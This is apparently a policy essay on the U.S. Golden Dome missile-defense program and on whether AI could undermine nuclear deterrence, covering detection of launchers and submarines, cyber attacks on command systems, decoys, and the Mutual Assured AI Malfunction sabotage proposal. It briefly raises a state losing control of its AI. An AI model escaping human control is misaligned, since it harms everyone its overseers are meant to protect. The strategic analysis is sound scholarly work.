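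The change did not itself expand U.S. missile defenses. The country still has 44 interceptors, the same number as in 2018. Trump's order went further than the law by directing the Pentagon to plan for Russian and Chinese attacks and setting a deadline.

### A first stage for surprise attacks and small arsenals

In May 2025 Trump said his administration had chosen a design for Golden Dome and would have the system in place within three years for $175 billion. He also said it would protect the country "close to 100%," according to The Spokesman-Review's *Defense panels still not clear on Golden Dome's attributes*. Seven months later, lawmakers who oversee the Pentagon still did not know what he meant to build. Senator Angus King, the senior minority member of the Senate panel on missile defense, wanted to know which parts of the country the system would protect.

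General Guetlein gave the first public outline of Golden Dome on September 17, 2026. He said the program was prioritizing defense against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack," according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Decapitation is a surprise attack on the leaders who would order retaliation. The Pentagon plans to finish a first stage by 2028, mainly by connecting existing defenses. By 2035 it plans to add directed-energy weapons, quantum technology, and better sensors and communications.

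The plan for 2028 is much closer to earlier policy than to the order. It still focuses on rogue states, and even the ABM Treaty let each country defend its capital. A decapitation attack might involve only a few missiles from a submarine near the coast, so a small defense could help, although the missiles' short flight would leave little time to use it. If the defense worked, it would mainly protect America's ability to retaliate, which should worry Russia and China less than a shield over American cities.

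It is harder to judge what the United States will have by 2035. Guetlein named technologies but did not say how many interceptors he wanted or how large an attack they should stop. The Pentagon says it keeps such details secret so that adversaries cannot exploit them. In August David Mosher, who directs national security analysis at CBO, said the Pentagon had refused his office's requests for briefings. Secrecy may well hide weaknesses from an attacker, but it also leaves Trump's order as one of the best guides to the program for Russian and Chinese planners.

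### Twelve companies and four milestones

The Space Force is using a prize competition to find out whether companies can build the orbital interceptors. In late 2025 and early 2026 its purchasing arm, Space Systems Command, awarded 20 agreements to 12 companies. The agreements are worth up to $3.2 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Reveals $3.2B in Space-Based Interceptor Awards for Golden Dome*. The companies include established contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon, and newer ones such as SpaceX, Anduril and True Anomaly. They are developing interceptors to hit missiles in the boost and midcourse phases, and hypersonic weapons as they glide.

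The competition has four milestones. By August 2026 all 12 companies had passed the first, which involved sending data from sensors to interceptors, demonstrating spacecraft engines on the ground, or both. To pass the second, a team must launch an interceptor to a designated location in space. Each team that succeeds will receive $126 million, and the first to do so will receive another $40 million. If 12 teams succeeded, this milestone would cost about $1.55 billion, nearly half the prize money.

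The table combines the program's overall schedule with the test dates in ExecutiveGov, which relays reporting by Bloomberg.

| Year | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Flight tests of prototype interceptors begin |
| 2028 | Golden Dome's first stage is ready, and the Space Force demonstrates orbital interceptors as part of the wider system |
| 2029 | In the final test, an interceptor must destroy a missile in flight |
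| 2030 | The Space Force could start buying successful designs |
| 2035 | Golden Dome's second stage is ready |

On this schedule, the first stage would be ready a year before the final test of whether an orbital interceptor can find and destroy a missile. Reaching a designated location is also much easier than hitting a missile in its boost phase.

According to CNA, Guetlein has called the orbital interceptors the riskiest part of the program because it is hard to build enough of them at an affordable price. At CBO's average of $22 million per satellite, the entire $3.2 billion would buy about 145, less than 2 percent of the number in CBO's design.

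### Half the money for 2027

Congress has funded much of Golden Dome through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The 2025 reconciliation law provided nearly $25 billion, including $5.6 billion for orbital interceptors. The Pentagon can spend this one-time funding over several years, but it does not give the program a regular annual budget.

Funding totals vary with what counts as Golden Dome. The regular defense spending bill for fiscal year 2026 included another $13.4 billion for the initiative, most of it for Missile Defense Agency programs, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on Golden Dome Funds*. Appropriators complained that they had too little information to oversee the work and directed the Pentagon to submit a spending plan and a system design.

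For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested $17.1 billion for Golden Dome through a second reconciliation bill and only $398 million in the regular budget. In August Guetlein warned that there would be no Golden Dome if Congress could not find a way to pay for it, according to Defense Daily's *Without Reconciliation, 'There Is No Golden Dome Because There Is No Funding'* (2026). Congress can keep the government open with a continuing resolution, which temporarily extends existing budgets, but that would hardly help a program with so little regular budget to extend. By mid-September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, thought a second round of reconciliation money was unlikely.

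On November 16 the Senate Appropriations Committee released a bill that would add $9.4 billion to the $398 million, bringing the total to a little over half of what the Pentagon wanted. The Republican-led committee supports Golden Dome but wrote that depending on reconciliation "threatens" its success (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The bill would eliminate the separate Golden Dome accounts and fund the work through two existing ones. The committee also wants an independent cost estimate because CBO's $1.2 trillion estimate is so far from the program's own figures, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

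The bill is only a proposal. When the committee released it, the chair had not announced a date to debate it, and the government was running on a continuing resolution due to expire on December 11, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Marcia Holmes, Golden Dome's deputy director, said the same week that she was not concerned because the program had already committed all its money to contracts. Current work can therefore continue for some time, but little money is left to start anything new. Even if the bill passes, the program will receive only about half the $18.5 billion a year implied by its own ten-year estimate.

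### Objections from Moscow and Beijing, and a silence in Shenzhen

In a May 2025 joint statement on strategic stability, China and Russia called Golden Dome deeply destabilizing. They objected to its orbital interceptors and its plans to attack missiles before launch, and argued that it ignored the link between offensive and defensive weapons.

Officials from the two countries held talks on missile defense that November. Russia's Defense Ministry said they had jointly analyzed factors that create strategic risks and discussed ways to reduce them, according to the Vietnamese outlet VTC News. The ministry gave no other details, so it is unclear whether the two countries are coordinating a response or only sharing assessments.

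On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, and issued a short declaration. *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Global Times, 2026) has four points, and only the last concerns nuclear weapons. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They did not mention missile defenses, weapons in space or limits on their arsenals. In the introduction they committed to "maintaining strategic stability," but officials use that phrase in several senses, and each government could claim that it was already doing so.

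The leaders set no date for the dialogue, and Putin conceded that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The promise of talks could still matter, because China has long resisted formal nuclear discussions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Russia and China may raise missile defense in the talks, but they may also have dropped the subject to get a declaration that Trump would sign.

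### A Chinese interceptor in orbit

A few weeks before the summit, China apparently tested an orbital interceptor of its own. Reuters reported, in The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test*, that the satellite Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth in late October. This would be the first publicly known attempt of its kind. Reuters relied on three unnamed people and could not determine whether the projectile hit the missile or where the missile came from.

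Reuters' first report, *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026), suggested a different purpose for the weapon. One of its four unnamed sources described it as part of a system for attacking other satellites. A Pentagon official confirmed that the department knew of a Chinese space weapon test, but the Pentagon declined to comment on the later report that the target was a missile. The evidence that a test took place is therefore stronger than the evidence that China was practicing missile defense. Both descriptions could be accurate, because an interceptor able to hit a missile in flight could probably hit a satellite too. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was unaware of the test and that China opposes putting weapons in space.

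Neither report contains evidence that China was responding to Golden Dome. China launched Shiyan-33 in March 2026, less than 14 months after Trump's order. That is a short time to design and build a new kind of weapon, so the work may well have begun earlier. China had already destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile in 2007. A single test also does not amount to a shield. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation told Reuters that China, like the United States, would need "thousands and thousands of interceptors" to cover the Earth.

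The United States acknowledged in September 2026 that it too has weapons in orbit. Mint's *Is the orbit next battlefield?* reports that experts think they are probably communications jammers. It also cites German reports that Russia is preparing to launch a satellite carrying a nuclear explosive. Russia has not commented. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional ones, so it does not prohibit orbital interceptors. The ABM Treaty did prohibit them, but it never applied to China. American officials have warned that a nuclear-armed satellite could threaten entire satellite networks, which would make it an obvious weapon to use against a constellation of interceptors.

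### What a partial shield could prevent

The Atlantic Council argues that a defense should deny an attacker any confidence of success, which is a strong case for Golden Dome that does not depend on stopping an all-out attack. It quotes Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, who thinks deterrence works best when an attacker expects both to fail and to suffer unacceptable retaliation.

This argument is most convincing for small attacks. In 2015 two senior Pentagon officials warned that Russian doctrine included threats of limited nuclear use to end a conventional war on Russia's terms. Suppose Russia threatened to fire two warheads at American air bases unless the United States stopped defending an ally. An American shield that could engage 20 warheads would force Russia to threaten a much larger attack to be sure of hitting anything. Such an attack would be more likely to bring full retaliation,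 so the threat would be harder to believe.

But this argument supports a modest shield. The existing one can engage about ten warheads, provided it can distinguish them from decoys. Supporters would need a different argument to justify thousands of interceptors in orbit. Russia could also threaten an ally's territory instead, where American defenses might be thinner.

North Korea's growing arsenal is another reason to expand the shield. The Atlantic Council notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency expects North Korea to have 50 ICBMs by 2035. If each carried one warhead and the United States fired four interceptors at each warhead, it would need 200 interceptors. Those interceptors could also engage 50 of the roughly 409 warheads on China's ICBMs. A U.S. first strike would have to destroy 88 percent of those warheads for a perfect shield of that size to stop the rest, compared with 97 percent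 for today's 44 interceptors. A shield meant only for North Korea would still give China some reason to build more warheads.

Supporters answer that America's rivals are expanding their forces anyway. The timing partly supports them, since Putin presented Avangard and Sarmat in 2018 and China began its silo fields in 2020, years before Trump's order. But both countries were already planning around American defenses by then, so Golden Dome could still add to a buildup it did not start.

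### Why critics fear a shield that does not work

Lamb and Grego argue that even an ineffective shield would put the United States in greater danger. A rival's simplest response is to load more warheads onto missiles it already has, and no treaty has prevented Russia from doing so since New START expired in February 2026. They also expect rivals to build more gliders, orbital bombardment systems, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons. They think even a working boost-phase defense would make a crisis faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes.

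There is little sign so far of the larger arsenals that Lamb and Grego predict. China's estimated stockpile has grown only slightly since early 2025, and Russia has not announced an increase. This is weak evidence against their prediction, because neither country has to hurry. The United States does not plan to buy orbital interceptors before 2030, and Russia could load many of its stored warheads before a large constellation of them was ready.

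Supporters and critics would disagree less if Golden Dome stopped at its first stage. The United States would be better protected against small attacks, and Lamb and Grego object mainly to a comprehensive defense and to boost-phase interceptors, which the Pentagon plans only to demonstrate by 2028. But Trump's order calls for much more than the first stage, and the US government has not promised to stop there.

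Such a promise would also be harder to verify than the ABM Treaty, which relied on radars too big to hide. Other countries can track satellites but may not be able to tell which ones carry interceptors. Chinese state media have described Shiyan-33 as a satellite for studying the space environment.

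## How AI could weaken a nuclear deterrent

A rival can watch the United States put thousands of interceptors into orbit, and it has years to respond. It may get much less warning if the United States uses artificial intelligence (AI) to better analyze the images and signals its satellites already collect. Some writers therefore expect AI to let one nuclear state disarm another, which missile defense has not done.

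*Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025), first published in *Foreign Affairs*, describes three ways AI could weaken a nuclear deterrent. It could help a state find and destroy its rival's weapons, disable the systems that carry the order to retaliate, or intercept what the rival launches. A state might also combine these methods, since missile defenses could intercept a few weapons that the first strike missed.

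### The claim that AI would be decisive

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a military advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents." He imagines robot factories multiplying rapidly and producing millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or what might slow this down.

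*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also takes seriously the prospect of one state dominating the others. According to the summary in *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, it argues that this prospect, together with the danger of a state losing control of its AI, would be threatening enough to call for a new security regime.

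Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect nuclear deterrence to survive because they think an attacker would struggle to find every hidden launcher and submarine and destroy them all at once, while its rivals worked to stop it. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large enough lead in AI could make such an attack affordable by the mid-2030s.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) finds logical arguments on both sides but no evidence that could settle the matter, because militaries have barely begun to use AI in their nuclear forces. We can still examine what better software could and could not change about each task.

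### Finding launchers on the road

Satellites, aircraft and intercepted radio signals already produce more data than human analysts can process. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Winter-Levy calls the search for mobile launchers a classic pattern-recognition problem. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are many pictures for training an algorithm. The algorithm could greatly reduce the area that an attacker has to search and then bombard.

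Suppose a launcher drives at 40 km per hour, analysts take an hour to find it in a satellite image, and the missile fired at it takes 30 minutes to arrive. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 60 km, an area of about 11,300 square km. If AI found it instantly, the area would shrink ninefold, to about 1,260 square km. An attacker could also shorten the missile's flight, which software cannot do, by firing from a submarine on a low trajectory. Pimpale says such a missile could cover 2,000 km in ten minutes. Combined with instant detection, that would reduce the area to about 140 square km. But in each case, a launcher that drove twice as fast could be anywhere in an area four times as large.

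Roads and terrain would make the real areas smaller. But Horowitz points out that the attacker also needs time to pass the launcher's position to the forces that will strike it.

An attacker with missile defenses may not need to destroy every launcher. China has 132 launchers for its road-mobile ICBMs, with about 188 warheads. If each launcher had a 95 percent chance of being destroyed, about seven launchers would survive on average, carrying about nine warheads. The United States has 44 interceptors, enough to fire four at each warhead. Without missile defenses, even a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher would leave a 73 percent chance that at least one survived. These figures exclude China's silos and submarines, and they assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. If the software used to find launchers failed to recognize one common way of hiding them,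 many would survive together.

The countermeasures are often simple. According to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, Russia and China could hang nets over roads, build decoy vehicles and have their launchers send fewer radio signals. If China built three convincing decoys for every launcher, an attacker would have to track 528 vehicles instead of 132. Lair and colleagues report that Russia developed its Peresvet laser to hide mobile missiles from reconnaissance satellites, and that China has fixed laser sites and probably a mobile version.

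AI will almost certainly make launchers easier to find, since much of the difficulty is in processing data, but it is much less certain that a leader could trust the results. The United States could test its software on its own vehicles, but it could not rehearse a simultaneous attack on China's launchers.

### Searching for submarines

Submarines are a harder target because the sea hides most of the signals a sensor could use. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and only low-frequency sound travels far. That sound bends and scatters on the way, and shipping is making the oceans noisier. Winter-Levy notes that nuclear submarines can be so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

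AI could combine weak clues to a submarine's location. Underwater microphones might pick up a faint sound, magnetic sensors might detect the steel hull, and radar satellites might detect a slight wake on the surface. Horowitz describes an American naval research program, Task Force Ocean, that sought to collect ocean data and train AI to outperform people at tracking.

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when it searches a vast area for a few objects. Suppose a system divides the ocean into 100,000 patches, ten of which contain a submarine. If it detects all ten but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the empty patches, it reports about 1,000 false contacts. Even if AI cut that number by 90 percent, there would still be about ten false contacts for every submarine.

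Pimpale proposes a large constellation of satellites carrying radar and lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. He writes that some frequencies of lidar can detect submarines within 200 meters of the surface, though only in clear weather. Each meter of water absorbs the same fraction of the remaining light, so if a thousandth survives the round trip to 100 meters, only a millionth survives the round trip to 200 meters. AI can pick a weaker signal out of the noise, but only if some of the light returns.

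Satellites would also lose track of submarines between passes. Pimpale accepts that only underwater drones could follow submarines continuously, and expects AI to make these drones more autonomous. Horowitz is doubtful because the drones have little room for batteries and cannot easily communicate underwater. Even monitoring the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines use would require so many sensors that batteries and electronics would also have to improve.

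AI might also speed up those improvements. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. The field would then make a century of progress by 2040, before the last of 12 planned American Columbia-class submarines began its first patrol. They offer this to illustrate how uncertain the future is. A tenfold speedup would be hard to achieve if researchers still had to build sensors and test them at sea.

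Submarine crews can counter efforts to find them by jamming sensors, playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or staying in well-defended waters near home. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory weapons for at least 20 years. That forecast seems reasonable if sensors keep improving at roughly their present rate.

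If AI helped rivals find missile submarines, the United States would have the most to lose, because it keeps a much larger share of its warheads on submarines than Russia or China does. The danger would begin before any attack. Shanahan points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a rival's ability to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence that it could retaliate.

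### Interfering with the order to retaliate

A surviving missile is useless if nobody can order its launch. The American system for detecting attacks and sending orders consists of more than 150 smaller systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI could help an attacker track mobile command posts or find weaknesses in software.

Winter-Levy considers cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to weaken command systems, and the hardest to assess from outside. Its main use might be to delay retaliation while other weapons destroyed the launchers. Pimpale mentions Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic that has found software vulnerabilities. He thinks an attacker is unlikely to take over a warning system but might confuse it or reduce the other side's confidence in it. Finding flaws in ordinary software is weak evidence that AI could do the same in nuclear networks,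 which are secret, varied and partly non-digital.

Defenders can use the same AI to find and repair flaws in their own networks. An attacker would also need continuous access to those networks, and its rival might discover the intrusion and interpret it as the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker could rehearse only on a model of the target, which would be no more accurate than its knowledge of the target.

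Some states have also prepared for losing their command systems. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to send the order to launch if its leaders did not respond after an attack, though Horowitz notes that accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

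Such precautions make retaliation more certain, but some also make mistakes more likely. Winter-Levy and Lalwani warn that a state worried about its communications might reduce the number of steps needed to launch, or give local crews more authority to launch.

### Recognizing the warhead

AI could also improve a shield by comparing data from several sensors to distinguish warheads from decoys, but the sensors' optics limit the detail in that data. Diffraction blurs a telescope's image just as it spreads a laser beam, and the same formula gives the smallest detail the telescope can make out. Suppose a kill vehicle has a 20 cm mirror and uses infrared light with a wavelength of 10 micrometers. A minute before impact, at a distance of 600 km, it cannot make out anything smaller than about 37 meters. It could not begin to see the shape of a 2-meter object until it was about 33 km away, with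 three seconds left. Before then, AI would have to judge each object by its brightness and how that brightness changes.

AI could be enough to defeat a careless attacker's decoys, because an algorithm might notice differences between a balloon and a warhead that are too slight for existing software to detect. But if the attacker hides the warhead in a balloon that matches the empty ones in temperature and motion, the data contain no difference to find.

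The algorithm also needs examples to learn from, and rivals have good reason to hide their decoys. Winter-Levy adds that rivals could stage misleading missile tests for American sensors to record. Engineers could generate artificial examples, but only of the decoys they had thought of.

If every interceptor used the same algorithm, all of them could make the same mistake, and firing more of them would not help.

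### Directing the interceptors

A computer can assign interceptors to targets much faster than a person can. If ten missiles are launched together and ten interceptors each choose one at random, an average of about 3.5 missiles will have nothing fired at them. With perfect coordination, every missile would face one interceptor. But the usual estimates of how many interceptors must orbit already assume perfect coordination, so AI would help the defender make do with that many interceptors, not fewer.

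Better coordination could help ground-based interceptors more if it let the defender fire them one at a time and stop after a hit. With a 55 percent success rate per interceptor and a limit of four shots per warhead, 44 interceptors could engage about 25 warheads instead of 11, provided sensors could confirm each result in time for another shot.

For orbiting interceptors, AI's clearest benefit would be a shorter release time. The table uses the simple constellation formula for an interceptor that flies at 4 km per second, with satellites covering latitudes up to 42.9°. Lair and colleagues estimate that China's new silo missiles burn for 190 seconds. The last row is a physical limit that no real system could reach.

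| Release time | Interceptors in orbit per missile, 190-second burn | Interceptors in orbit per missile, 100-second burn |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 330 | 2,280 |
| 30 seconds | 270 | 1,410 |
| 15 seconds | 225 | 955 |
| 0 seconds | 190 | 690 |

Cutting the release time from 45 to 15 seconds reduces the number of interceptors needed by a factor of about 1.5 against missiles that burn for 190 seconds and 2.4 against missiles that burn for 100 seconds. But if the rival replaces its 190-second missiles with 100-second ones, a defender that already has the 15-second release needs more than four times as many interceptors. That is nearly three times as many as it needed with the 45-second release against the slower missiles. Even releasing interceptors the instant the missile launches would not make up for the faster burn.

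The defender might still gain a temporary advantage, because a rival could take years to develop and deploy a new missile, while new software might be ready sooner. Software cannot remove all of the delay in detecting a launch, however, because satellites cannot see a missile through thick cloud.

### Interceptors from automated factories

According to CNA, General Guetlein has named AI and directed-energy weapons as the most promising ways to reduce the cost of each interception. Pimpale argues that AI could even reverse the cost-exchange ratio, so that stopping a missile would cost less than building one. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware by a factor of ten.

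His main evidence comes from the financial accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development make up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22 percent. Most of this spending goes to office work. The remaining 31 to 51 percent covers production and launches.

If AI did all the research and administration at no cost, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting production costs by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale thinks this is possible because much production work is also engineering and because components are overpriced. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. His argument is plausible for individual components, but applying it to a whole interceptor is a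 large extrapolation.

Orbital interceptors would be far too expensive even if prices fell tenfold from 2012 levels, because the defender would still spend at least 53 times as much as the attacker.

Cheaper production would help ground-based interceptors more. At a tenth of its planned price, a Next Generation Interceptor would cost about $11 million, compared with $20 million for a missile with one warhead. Four interceptors would cost about $44 million. If the missile also released nine convincing balloon decoys and the defender fired one interceptor at each object, the interceptors would cost about $110 million. Cheap production would therefore threaten a rival most if the defender could also recognize decoys.

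All these ratios hold only if the rival's costs stay the same. If the rival had similar AI, its missiles and decoys would become cheaper too, so Pimpale's argument depends on a large and lasting gap in AI between the two countries.

Aschenbrenner's robot factories would change the problem by making far more interceptors. By the simple formula, a million interceptors in orbit could engage about 700 missiles that burned for 100 seconds and were launched together from one area. This is physically possible, but at Lair and colleagues' estimate of 715 kg each, a million interceptors would weigh 715,000 tonnes, enough to fill about 41,000 SpaceX Falcon 9 rockets. Replacing them every five years would take another 8,200 launches a year. The factories might build larger rockets to reduce the number of launches, but rivals would almost certainly notice a project this large and might attack it before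 it was finished.

### Using AI to hide

The country under threat can use AI too. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who wrote *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), has argued that AI could improve military deception enough to offset advances in surveillance. A state might use AI to plan when to move its launchers, to make decoys behave like real vehicles, or to plant false information where a rival's intelligence agencies would find it.

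The hider has the easier task because it only has to leave the attacker in doubt. The attacker has to be nearly certain about every weapon and certain that it has seen through every deception. Geist has also argued that some of the necessary calculations may be impossible even for extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

This advantage is smaller if the hider does not know what the attacker can see. A state cannot design a good decoy without some idea of which details the rival's software looks for. Since the software may use existing satellites and data, the state might not realize that its old methods of hiding have stopped working.

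### Whether a leader would act on it

AI's effect on a nuclear deterrent depends partly on whether rivals adapt as quickly as AI improves. Winter-Levy thinks dangerous periods could arise if they don't, either because AI improves very suddenly or because governments are slow. For part of the Cold War, the United States was unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines, until the Soviets adapted. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI able to automate its own research could leave rivals further behind, and they want governments to watch for this.

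They also doubt that a leader would exploit such a gap. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president would have to order hundreds or thousands of nuclear strikes based on a system that nobody could fully test. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

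AI could weaken deterrence in a crisis even if it couldn't reliably find all of a rival's weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns of automation bias, the tendency of people under stress to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment. A leader who already expected an attack might also strike first with much less than certainty of success. As Winter-Levy explains, supporters of damage limitation see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20, so they would value AI that found most of a rival's weapons.

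A rival's fear that AI will weaken its deterrent could do harm even if AI never does. Horowitz argues that states confident in their ability to retaliate have little reason to take risks with AI in their nuclear forces, while less confident states may automate more. They might, for example, rely on AI to detect an attack and prepare to launch on its warning. Engineers would have to train such a system mostly on simulated attacks, because there have been hardly any real ones.

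Horowitz also sees reasons for restraint. Military leaders want weapons that work and that they control, and the United States declared in 2022 that it would keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Faster detection might also give leaders more time to think. These reasons are less persuasive for a country with a few vulnerable missiles than for one with a large, well-protected force, because the country with fewer missiles would have more to fear from a rival's AI and less time to check its own.

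## Where the comparison between missile defense and AI holds and fails

Suppose a country uses AI to build defenses that could stop nearly everything a nuclear rival might fire, and sincerely wants only to protect its own people. No state has ever had such a shield, so the best evidence is how rivals have responded to much weaker ones. It suggests four lessons:

1. Rivals respond to a defense they expect, long before it works.
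2. Assurances that a defense is purely protective do not settle the matter.
3. Countermeasures usually cost less than the defense.
4. Limits on defenses last when each side can check that the other is keeping them.

Each lesson grew out of particular features of missile defense, and AI shares only some of them.

### Preparing for a shield that does not exist

Soviet leaders began responding to Reagan's program when its beam weapons were still far too weak to stop a missile, because their own new missiles would take years to develop. But they never deployed their planned countermeasures to an American shield, and the number of warheads Russia deployed fell after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

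AI gives planners at least as much reason to assume the worst as missile defense does, because they cannot photograph an algorithm. A side that thinks it is losing the AI race may respond in extreme ways even if it is wrong, according to AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*.

There is little sign of such fear so far. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research institute RAND, reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* adds that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. A government that doesn't expect superintelligence won't prepare for it, so China might react late and in a hurry.

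### Promises about superintelligence

American officials say their homeland interceptors are meant to stop missiles from states like North Korea, but Russia and China still plan against them because a later president could buy more interceptors or change their purpose.

AI shares this problem. Software that finds one country's mobile launchers can probably learn to find another's. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Such a promise would be even weaker than one about interceptors. States keep their word partly because others can punish them for breaking it, and Delaney points out that this threat would no longer work against a state with a decisive advantage.

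Delaney considers whether the United States could strengthen the promise by writing rules into its AI models that forbid them to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block any new AI without the same safeguard. China would still have to trust that the American military was using those models. Delaney also notes that even a dominant United States might leave China alone, because it would lose trade in a confrontation and might put some American cities at risk. That gives China a reason to expect restraint, but China would not want to rely on it for its survival.

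Physical limits can reassure a rival better than promises can. Short-range interceptors beside a missile silo cannot protect a distant city, whoever is president. Some uses of AI are limited in a similar way. For example, an algorithm that helps a country move and hide its own launchers makes its retaliation more certain without exposing other countries' launchers. But a country that wants AI to protect its cities from a nuclear attack has to find, disable or intercept its rival's weapons, and being able to do that threatens the rival's ability to retaliate.

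### Cheap countermeasures need time

Missile defenses have cost more than the offense needed to overcome them, mainly for physical reasons such as orbits, burn times and the lack of air in space. Better software changes none of these, so this pattern will probably hold for AI-assisted defenses unless manufacturing becomes far cheaper for one side than for the other. The pattern is less certain to hold for the search for launchers and submarines, and least certain for attacks on command networks, where outsiders cannot judge the cost of either attack or defense.

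Even a cheap countermeasure works only if there is time to deploy it. Russia and China have about five years between Trump's order for Golden Dome and the first possible purchases of orbital interceptors, and they can watch the satellite launches after that. Five years may be too short to develop a new missile, but it is long enough to load stored warheads onto existing ones.

An AI advance could come without warning if it consists of better software for satellites and sensors already in place. A rival that discovered it late would have time only for hurried responses that make a crisis more dangerous, such as preparing to launch on warning or attacking first.

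The comparison with missile defense holds better if AI mainly contributes by designing new hardware. Factories would still have to build the interceptors or undersea drones, and rivals could see many of them being deployed. Mazarr expects many of the advantages of advanced AI to take years to materialize, because people have to validate discoveries and manufacture products. That delay would shrink if AI could do this work too.

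### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A rival that fears running out of time could sabotage the AI project itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might escape nuclear deterrence altogether. If it lost control of the AI, every country would be in danger. Rivals would see such a project as a threat to their survival, and they have the means to disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. No state should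 risk a bid for dominance if every state knows that others would sabotage it.

Sabotage could start with covert interference in training and escalate to cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds attacks on chip supply chains and suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default, without any agreement.

Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, but MAIM requires it to act before its rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. That comparison makes MAIM look safer than it is, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses Cold War deterrence, in which peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

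### When to attack a data center

The proposal's hardest problem is deciding when a project has become dangerous enough to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest setting the threshold at the point where a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help, which they call an "intelligence recursion." *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that companies hand research over to AI gradually, so a state could approach a recursion in many small steps, none of them big enough to justify an attack. MIRI also worries that the recursion might happen too fast for rivals to respond.

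Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise threshold. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test the limit. This is a fair point about deterrence in general, but a cyberattack that shut down the power grid would be obvious to everyone, whereas a rival might not notice that an AI company had stopped needing its researchers.

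Spying on AI projects could easily mislead a country. In an example from AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. A country could just as easily underestimate its rival. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less money and computing power than leading American ones, and senior American officials said it had surprised them.

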